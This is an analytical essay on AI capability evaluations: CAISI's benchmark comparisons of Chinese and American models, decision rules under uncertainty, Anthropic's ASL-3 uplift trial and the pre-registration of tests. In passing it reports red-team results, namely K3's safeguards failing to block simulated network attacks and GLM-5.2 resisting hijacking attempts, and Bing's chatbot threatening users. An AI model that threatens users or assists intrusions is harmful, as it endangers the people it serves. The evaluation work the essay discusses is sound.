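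|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

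On the science and mathematics tests and SWE-Bench, six in all, V4 averages about 88% and Opus 4.6 about 87%. On the other three, V4 averages about 41% and Opus 4.6 about 56%. An analyst can get almost any size of gap between those extremes by changing the weights:

| Weighting | V4 | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six tests only | 87.8 | 87.2 | +0.7 |
| All nine tests equally | 72.1 | 76.9 | −4.8 |
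| Four domains equally, without abstract reasoning | 67.3 | 72.7 | −5.3 |
| All five domains equally | 63.1 | 70.7 | −7.7 |
| The other three tests only | 40.7 | 56.3 | −15.7 |

CAISI weighted each domain equally, and each test equally within its domain. ARC-AGI-2 therefore carries a fifth of the weight in this table, as much as the three mathematics tests combined. The item response model shifts weight further from mathematics, because a task's influence on the estimate of an AI model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of solving the task. This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and about 0.04 for one it solves 96% of the time. V4 and Opus 4.6 both scored above 90% in mathematics, so those tests barely affect their ranking.

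Reweighting the tests changes the size of the gap more easily than it changes which model is ahead. V4 draws level with Opus 4.6 only if the six tests on which they are close carry about 96% of the weight. The single score rests on the assumption that the abler model is abler at everything, but V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four tests by one to five points and lost on three by 14 to 17. A school looking for a mathematics tutor and an agency worried about hacking should therefore look at results from different tests.

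### Does the choice of tests show bias?

The reweighting shows that CAISI could influence the verdict through its choices, but it doesn't show that CAISI made those choices to hurt DeepSeek. Equal weight for each domain is one of the first rules an analyst would try. Including hard and private tests also makes sense, because tests that every model nearly passes can't distinguish between models, and a developer may have trained on public tests. DeepSeek had the same freedom to choose, and more to gain from choices that favored its model.

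CAISI wrote that it had committed to its benchmark suite in advance and had not selected benchmarks by their results, which, if true, removes the most damaging suspicion. It did not cite a dated public record of the commitment, so outsiders have to take its word. One of its charts shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only those from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". Someone who saw only the chart would miss the tests on which V4 kept up, though CAISI printed the full table on the same page.

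The findings on cost are evidence against a simple charge of bias. In September, Lutnick's department had announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones, but seven months later it published evidence that the newest one, V4, usually cost less. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text that developers charge for, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4's price was higher for new input ($1.74 per million tokens against $0.75) and lower for output ($3.48 against $4.50), so which model is cheaper depends on the task.

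CAISI also took care to test Chinese models fairly. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for V4 and checked that it could reproduce the company's result on one test. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from the developer, Z.ai. It found that scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who wanted the model to look worse could have left it out and still reported the scores accurately.

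A slant is easier to find in the wording. CAISI's evaluation described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Both models scored 40% on one of the two cyber tests, but Kimi scored 51% on the other, up from DeepSeek's 37%. Another writer might have called that second result a large advance.

### Is the gap widening?

Estimates of how far Chinese models lagged American ones in 2026 mostly fell between four and eight months. In April, Mahmood testified to the House China committee that China was "generally considered" about seven months behind. CAISI estimated eight months in May. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks, it judged GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The British government's AI Security Institute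 (UK AISI) also found the two models level on narrow cyber tasks.

CAISI changed the test suite between May and July, which may partly explain why China seems to be catching up in these figures. It dropped abstract reasoning, on which V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In the table of weightings, leaving out abstract reasoning cuts V4's deficit by nearly a third. Committing to tests before evaluating one model does not ensure that the next model will face the same tests.

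The lag in months is also very sensitive to small differences in test scores. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two points of each other on the seven tests outside cybersecurity that CAISI reported for both models, and GLM-5.2 did about seven points better on the hacking puzzles. Yet CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months after GPT-5.

Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether the gap was growing, because it can be measured in points or in months. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points. If that represents eight months of American progress, the frontier was rising by nearly 60 points a month. If the pace rose to 120 points a month and China stayed eight months behind, the lead would roughly double to 960 points without changing in months. Months are probably the more useful unit for security, because they measure how long defenders have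 before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones.

### Kimi K3 and its two readings

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results from a quick joint test that covered only hacking.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in cyber. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of 41 tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

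Lutnick correctly posted that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". The same results could have supported a warning, because K3 was about to become the most capable hacking model that anyone could download, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Both institutes added cautions that apply to either interpretation. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for attackers, and K3's overall cyber score had a wide margin of error because it came from a single benchmark.

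The British institute's participation makes the measurements more credible, since it has no interest in selling American models, but it had no control over which half of the findings Lutnick quoted.

### What gets published

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. An executive order of 2 June had told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep working and, where possible, publishing, partly because it had publicly compared Chinese models with American ones and had helped businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms".

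CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the month after Budd's letter. NIST also lists an item on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. All of these evaluations test a Chinese model and use American models for comparison. If the government publishes its findings about Chinese models and keeps those about American models classified, readers will know far more about the faults of Chinese models than about those of American ones, even if every figure is accurate.

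Budd's letter is also a clear case of the legitimising use of research that Boswell described. Boswell expected an insecure organisation to use research to defend its own position, but in this case a senator used CAISI's research on China to defend CAISI.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). One of the chairmen, Moolenaar, had made the original request for government tests of Chinese models.

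The joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee also published, compares Chinese AI to equipment from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. The chairmen cite NIST's finding that the newest model from Z.ai (which they call by its older name, Zhipu) was the most capable open-weight model in cyber so far. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai itself had delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

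Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The chairmen also want the government to evaluate Chinese models systematically.

In 2025 Lutnick had argued that Chinese models were dangerous because they were weak, but the chairmen now argued that they were dangerous partly because they were strong. Both claims can be true, since a model can be easy to hijack and also good at hacking. But because opposite results led to the same recommendation, it probably rested on something other than the test results.

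The cyber finding is also a weak reason for the proposed ban. Barring federal agencies from using GLM-5.3 would not stop criminals from downloading it, so its hacking ability is mainly a reason to strengthen defences, which the report also recommends. The case for the ban rests more on the risks of hidden behaviour and of dependence on the models. The chairmen relied on other evidence for those risks, including classified briefings, company documents and the Huawei precedent.

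### The response in China

Chinese state media have mostly attacked the motive for such tests rather than disputing the numbers. In *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, a Global Times article, Gao and Huang (2026) quote a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences that calls running security tests on Chinese models and publishing risk reports "a typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect." The team criticizes think tanks, universities and security firms, and the article's examples do not include CAISI's evaluations.

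Their best evidence comes from Americans. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote in July that there was no need to ban open-source models, because the government could "direct every agency to issue soft law that creates FUD", meaning fear, uncertainty and doubt. They also quote an Axios report in which a source described a push inside the government to highlight security problems in Chinese models as an alternative to a ban. This suggests that some people in or near the government wanted alarming findings for their effect on customers. It does not show that CAISI's staff produced such findings on request, and the V4 cost figures would have been a poor way to alarm customers.

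Chinese state media also select evidence. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited evaluations that put Kimi K3 close to the world's leading closed models. It appeared the day before CAISI and the British institute published less favorable results.

### How far did the tests change policy?

The tests have clearly led to more testing. Congress paid for further comparisons, Budd used the existing ones to defend the body that made them, and the House chairmen asked for a systematic programme. The tests have also helped make it common to describe China as a number of months behind. A number repeated in testimony and reports can gradually influence officials, as Weiss described, even when few of them know how much it depends on the choice of benchmarks.

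Restrictions that depended on a test result are much harder to find. LaHood's bill came before the DeepSeek evaluation. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, well before CAISI tested any of the company's models. By September 2026 Congress was considering a bill that, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, so officials would know what to publicise before they ran any tests.

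The cyber results are the most likely exception. Two governments jointly measured an ability that was spreading quickly, and the House chairmen revised an assumption partly because of the results. That revision made their case more urgent, but they had begun their investigation in April, before CAISI published anything on V4, GLM-5.2 or K3.

A result in favour of a Chinese model would better show whether the tests influence policy. CAISI produced one in July, when it found that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. Four months later the chairmen recommended barring all Chinese-developed models from federal systems unless they receive a waiver.

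## How much evidence should a policy require?

Two people can accept every figure in an evaluation and still disagree about whether it justifies a restriction, because one wants proof of danger before acting and the other wants proof of safety before release. More data will help only if they agree on how much evidence is enough, and they can't derive that threshold from the data.

### The price of a mistake

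In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) noted that nobody can completely verify a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, a drug company should be much surer that a medicine does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than a factory should be that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever thought about it in those terms.

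The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the name inductive risk to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) applied the idea to studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Toxicologists dosed rats and compared their cancer rates with those of undosed rats. A strict standard of statistical significance reduces false alarms but misses more real harms. False alarms lead to too much regulation, which burdens industry, while missed harms lead to too little, which harms public health. Researchers can reduce both errors by using more animals, but a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. With a fixed number of rats, whoever sets the standard is also choosing whether industry or the public will bear more of the errors.

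Some philosophers objected that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, since they can report how probable it is and leave officials to decide whether that is high enough. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. This does not clearly follow, since people can offer a rough estimate without being committed to it. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, but agrees with critics that his argument is flawed.

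Douglas's better answer is that scientists make many of these judgments before anyone calculates a probability. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists re-examined its rat liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted. Their count led Maine to relax its rules. An official who saw only the final risk estimate could not have known, or allowed for, how the pathologists had treated borderline slides. Graders in an AI uplift study make similar judgments when they mark a plan that might almost have worked.

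### A rule for deciding

A simple decision rule makes the value judgment visible. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L the loss that a restriction would avoid, and C the cost of restricting. A government should restrict if

p × L > C, which is the same as p > C/L.

Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1. If it would avoid a loss of 100, it is justified when the probability of that loss is above 1%. If it would avoid a loss of 10, the probability must be above 10%. Two ministers who accept the same estimate of 5% can therefore make opposite decisions if one thinks the loss would be 100 and the other thinks it would be 10. The first expects to avoid a loss of 5 and restricts, while the second expects to avoid a loss of only 0.5 and does not. Neither has misread the evidence, and a more exact estimate would lead them to the same decision only if it fell below 1% or rose above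 10%.

The loss that a restriction avoids may be much smaller than the loss people fear. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 and restricting a model would cause a loss of 1, the restriction is justified when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1%. But if attackers could do nine-tenths of the same damage with another model, restricting this one avoids a loss of only 10, and the required probability rises to 10%. The losses from restricting include lost benefits, such as research that a filter blocks, and any new danger that the restriction creates.

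Every capability threshold implies a judgment about how bad unnecessary safeguards are compared with missed dangers. The higher a developer sets its threshold, the more weight it gives to avoiding unnecessary safeguards, even if nobody there has thought about it that way.

### The case against waiting

Politicians who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 said it lacked evidence. Members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues in response that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they are asking for.

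Companies control much of the evidence about AI risks. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about writing down dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the academics who might investigate them.

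Of seven leading developers, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, a type of dangerous-capability test. The list omits OpenAI's GPT-4 study, which was then eighteen months old. If a government had to wait for uplift data before acting, a developer could delay the rule by not running the trial.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. They print three quotations and ask readers to guess which is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the congressional letter about SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former research chief at British American Tobacco who helped organise its campaign of delay and later wrote, "A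 demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison with smoking is a good reason to ask who benefits from a demand for proof, but it is not evidence that AI is dangerous. By 1965 researchers had followed large numbers of smokers and counted their deaths, and nobody has a comparable record for biological attacks planned with AI. That the quotations are similar also proves less than it seems to, because people who were right to ask for more evidence would have used much the same words.

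Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They do not want governments to ban whatever nobody can prove safe, and they accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think thin evidence is a reason to hurry with process rules, because these rules produce evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering advanced models with the government, outside assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the only proposal the United States had fully adopted as of February 2025 was a government institute for AI.

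The decision rule explains why this can make sense. Suppose a ban costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 10, which puts its bar at 10%. A reporting requirement might cost only 0.01 and avoid a loss of 1 by helping officials act in time, which puts its bar at 1%. But the bar is this low only if the requirement costs little. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unneeded paperwork "practically negligible", which is more plausible for registering a model than for an outside assessment that delays its release.

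### The case for a standard of proof

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors made the best-known case for evidence-based AI policy in a 2024 article. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, they say if governments pursue "highly committal" policy, the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. When Bommasani and a slightly larger group restated the case in July 2025, they listed company affiliations.

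The 2025 version acknowledges that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to block action. It proposes being clearer about what counts as evidence. In particular, Bommasani and his co-authors want evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government could restrict a model for giving out facts that anyone can look up, hindering researchers but not attackers. They also favour defences that would help regardless of how much danger AI adds, such as controls on companies that sell biological materials.

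The two groups agree on several policies. Bommasani's group also wants governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They differ mainly over whether to impose costly restrictions while the evidence is still coming in.

Precaution without a standard of proof is a problem because the bar C/L falls towards zero as the imagined loss grows. If the loss is a million times the cost of restricting, any probability above one in a million is enough, and no practical experiment could show that a risk is lower than that. An opponent can then imagine an equally vast loss from the restriction, such as a hostile state gaining permanent military control or cures arriving too late for millions of people. If neither side has to support its probability, the same reasoning justifies both a ban and a crash programme.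 Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar worry about extinction estimates.

The burden of proof can settle a decision before any test is run. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators stop development of high-risk AI unless the assumptions behind its evaluations very probably hold. They also say that nobody can yet justify some of those assumptions for an AI system acting on its own, so under their rule no reassuring test result about that danger could allow development to continue. Someone can defend a halt on these grounds, but the defence depends mainly on who should have to prove what, and the evaluations add little to it. Test results also could not change the mind of an official who will regulate only after an observed catastrophe.

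### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were stronger than those it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the relevant capability threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

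Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 had reached this threshold. According to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. The company therefore had the burden of proving that the model was safe. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company was not certain that the model posed a severe risk but could not rule out that it would help "a novice terrorist".

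The safeguards included AI filters that read questions and answers and block help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The filters use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, but vetted organisations could get exemptions, and Anthropic could still sell the model. When the burden is this modest and thousands of lives could be lost, a probability well below 1% might be enough to justify acting. This argument for the decision is sound, but Anthropic's announcement gave no figure for the probability, the loss or the burden. The loss avoided also depends on how well the filters work, and the public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) omits some details, partly because they could help attackers.

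### What result would have reversed it?

Anthropic's system card describes an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

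Anthropic had judged that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, which the company thought was too close to the 2.8 limit. That was reasonable with so few participants. If the true averages were at the edges of the published margins, the ratio could be as high as 6.3 (76% with Opus 4 and 12% without the model) or as low as 1.3 (50% with and 38% without).

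The upper threshold was less well chosen, because a ratio of 5 could not be reached. When people without the model average 25%, even perfect scores with it are only four times as high. Anthropic also set an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Participants could have reached it only if it meant a score of 80% rather than a gain of 80 points, since the largest possible gain was 75 points.

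Anthropic seems to have asked for stronger proof of safety from Opus 4 than from Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released under its older safeguards. On two tests in which models worked through the steps of acquiring a virus, scores below 50% counted as ruling out the danger and scores above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, in the range that called for more evaluation, but Anthropic stressed that these scores were below the upper threshold. Anthropic did have other evidence for Sonnet 4's safety, including Deloitte's finding that it was about as helpful as the previous model. However, the uplift trial had used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one.

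A lower result could therefore lead to weaker safeguards, at least for the lesser model. A reassuring result for Opus 4 would probably not have led Anthropic to release it without ASL-3 safeguards, though a worrying one could have led the company to add still more protection. Anthropic explains that after it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready and start improving them. The results for Sonnet 3.7, which suggested that later models would soon be near the threshold, probably informed the decision more than the tests of Opus 4 did. Anthropic said all this openly, and said that it might remove the safeguards if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

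Anthropic also said it had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, objected that the company's policy did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The claim about ASL-4 still had some meaning, because in March 2025 Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

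Later evidence has not settled whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. In the laboratory trial of summer 2025, novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without it, which suggests that the safeguards may not have been needed, but the fourfold gain on written biology problems is evidence that they were. Anthropic still called the decision precautionary in a later account.

The evidence about later models is clearer. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. This supports Anthropic's expectation in early 2025 that its models would soon cross that threshold, and so its case for preparing early. But it can't show that Opus 4 had already crossed it.

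Anthropic has since put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes risk reports central. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*, the company acknowledged that key assumptions behind its original policy had not fully worked out. An overall judgment suits ambiguous evidence better than a single threshold does, but outsiders have a harder time knowing in advance what result would change the company's decision.

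### What an honest argument has to state

Rudner thought scientists could be more objective if they were precise about the value judgments they make. For AI policy, that means stating the estimate, the losses from error and the burden of proof separately. The estimate should come with its range and the test or forecast behind it. The losses should be given for both possible mistakes, restricting a harmless model and releasing a harmful one, along with who would bear them.

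The burden of proof determines what happens when the estimate is too uncertain to compare with the bar. Suppose the bar is 1%, and testers can say only that the probability of harm is between 0.1% and 10%. A government will restrict the model if developers must prove it safe, but not if restrictions require proof of danger. An official could instead pick a single figure from the range, but would then have to defend it, because the choice determines the outcome.

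Anthropic's case in May 2025 would then be roughly that it did not know whether Opus 4 gave novices significant help, and that missing a real danger would be far worse than blocking some legitimate questions. It would therefore keep the safeguards until it could show that they were unnecessary. A critic could accept the uncertainty and still dispute how the two harms compare, for example by showing how much vaccine research the filters had blocked. Newsom's call for empirical evidence needs to be spelled out in the same way, since he did not say how much evidence would have been enough for him to sign the bill.

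## Does fixing the method in advance help?

Testers who write down their method and decision rule before they see any results have fewer ways to steer the answer. This is called pre-registration, and researchers usually do it by posting a dated plan on a public website. Suppose a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and an AI model affects none of them. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the testers name one main outcome beforehand, the chance of a false alarm on that outcome is 5%. They can still analyse the other nine, but readers can see from the plan that these were not the main test.

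A registered report goes further than an ordinary pre-registration. Researchers send a journal their question and method, reviewers criticise both, and the journal agrees to publish the study before the results are known. An ordinary pre-registration does not stop researchers from leaving a disappointing study unpublished, or a journal from rejecting it for being dull.

### Heart trials and psychology papers

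*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

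Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome at the end, nearly half the trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier rate.

This does not prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Registration began for all the trials at the same point, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add, and the institute had become directly involved in designing and running most of its trials. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. Their table also shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had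 funding before 2000, the year the US trial registry opened, so many must have registered when they were already under way.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. They think reduced bias plausibly explains part of the gap. But researchers choose the format, and may choose it for ideas they doubt or for replications of other people's studies. Comparisons of ordinary pre-registered psychology studies with unregistered ones have given mixed results, so the journal's promise to publish whatever the results may matter more than fixing the plan in advance.

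Plans also do little if nobody compares them with the published paper. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that 46 of 147 properly registered trials (31%) published a main outcome that differed from the registered one. The change favoured a significant result in 19 of the 23 cases where they could tell its direction. Many trials were not registered at all. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review covering 5,144 trials, estimates that the registered share rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015, although leading medical journals had by then made registration a condition of publication.

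### Registering tests of AI

Machine-learning researchers have long held back some data for a final test, but that still leaves them free to choose what the model predicts. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten shares can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation in the same data.

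One proposal is to register a study in two stages. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data and the measure of success. Before the final test, they record the finished model, any changes to the plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. Six doctoral students tried this in 90-minute sessions. Several had to be reminded to commit to one choice, and three said they would respond to a poor final result in ways that reused the test data, which would make the new score unreliable. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how people used the registration form but not whether the form made their results more accurate.

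Language models make searching for a result very cheap. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. Vaccaro argues that the low price is a problem because rerunning the published version does not reveal the versions that the researcher discarded. This is a reply to some economists who see little point in registering an experiment that takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro proposes registering the exact model and prompts, along with a history of what the researcher tried first.

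The most important registered AI evaluation so far is the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. They registered it before participants began work and registered the analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. They made several changes along the way:

- On the second day they added an easier standard for the pipetting task so that more people could move on.
- After the trial they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had been given too little material to reach it.
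- They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

They made the last two changes before they knew which group would benefit, and disclosed all three changes. Registration also limited which result they could present as the main finding, so they led with the main outcome they had registered rather than the significant result for cell culture among people who attended regularly.

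*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, has stricter rules. Its plan held some models back until the end and allowed the researchers to read those models' results only once. If they repaired the testing software after running one of these models, it no longer counted as unseen and they had to start again with another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, also lists its departures from its registered plan. But it establishes only that the plan dates from before the paper's release, which is a weaker assurance than a date before data collection.

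Carro, Burnell and colleagues found in *PREP-Eval* that some of the largest AI companies, in recent reports on their own models, say very little about why they included particular tests or whether they ran others.

### What a registration would contain

Carro and colleagues offer a general protocol for planning and registering evaluations, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether a dated public plan came before the evaluation was built. Neither decides what a particular test should trigger. A registration that was meant to guide a release decision could look like this invented one:

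| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new model does not substantially help people with one university biology course do laboratory work resembling the production of a virus |
| Model | The exact version intended for release, with refusals switched off |
| Tasks | Three harmless laboratory tasks; success means finishing all three in 12 weeks |
| Elicitation budget | Two days' training per participant, and 300 hours of specialists' time to prepare prompts and tools |
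| Comparison group | People with the internet and one named older model, which stays the same in later trials |
| Statistic | Difference in success rates, with a 90% interval, counting all 200 people assigned to each group |
| Threshold | 10 percentage points |
| Action if the whole interval is below 10 | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| Action if the interval includes 10 | Release only with stronger safeguards, and repeat the trial |
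| Action if the whole interval is above 10 | No release until outside testers have tried and failed to get past the safeguards |

The plan should also state the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart want developers to defend.

Suppose 20% of the comparison group succeed. If 22% succeed with the new model, the interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, and the company can release the model with ordinary safeguards. If 28% succeed, the interval is about 1 to 15, so the stronger safeguards apply. If 40% succeed, it is about 13 to 27, and the company has to wait.

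This rule also removes a reason to run a small trial. With 40 people per group, the interval would extend about 15 points on either side of the result, so the stronger safeguards would apply even if the two groups did equally well. Under the more familiar rule that a company may release a model if its trial finds "no significant uplift", a small trial makes release easier. But a larger trial costs more, and 400 participants is more than twice as many as Hong and colleagues had.

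### Registering the response

In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky explains if-then commitments, an idea he helped develop. A developer or regulator promises that if a model has a certain capability, its release or development will wait until certain protections are in place. People can sign without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will have that capability.

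His main example is a model that could advise someone on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The commitment applies if the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model.

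This fixes the response in advance but not the method. Karnofsky says most of the tests in use are fairly simple and much easier than the real task. A company that has promised only the response can still wait for the results before deciding which tests count. The laboratory trial, by contrast, registered its method, but nobody was obliged to act on the results.

Karnofsky also suggests an escape clause, similar to the one OpenAI later adopted, for a developer whose less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. He does not expect voluntary promises to hold back companies racing for large profits, and wants regulation to take over eventually.

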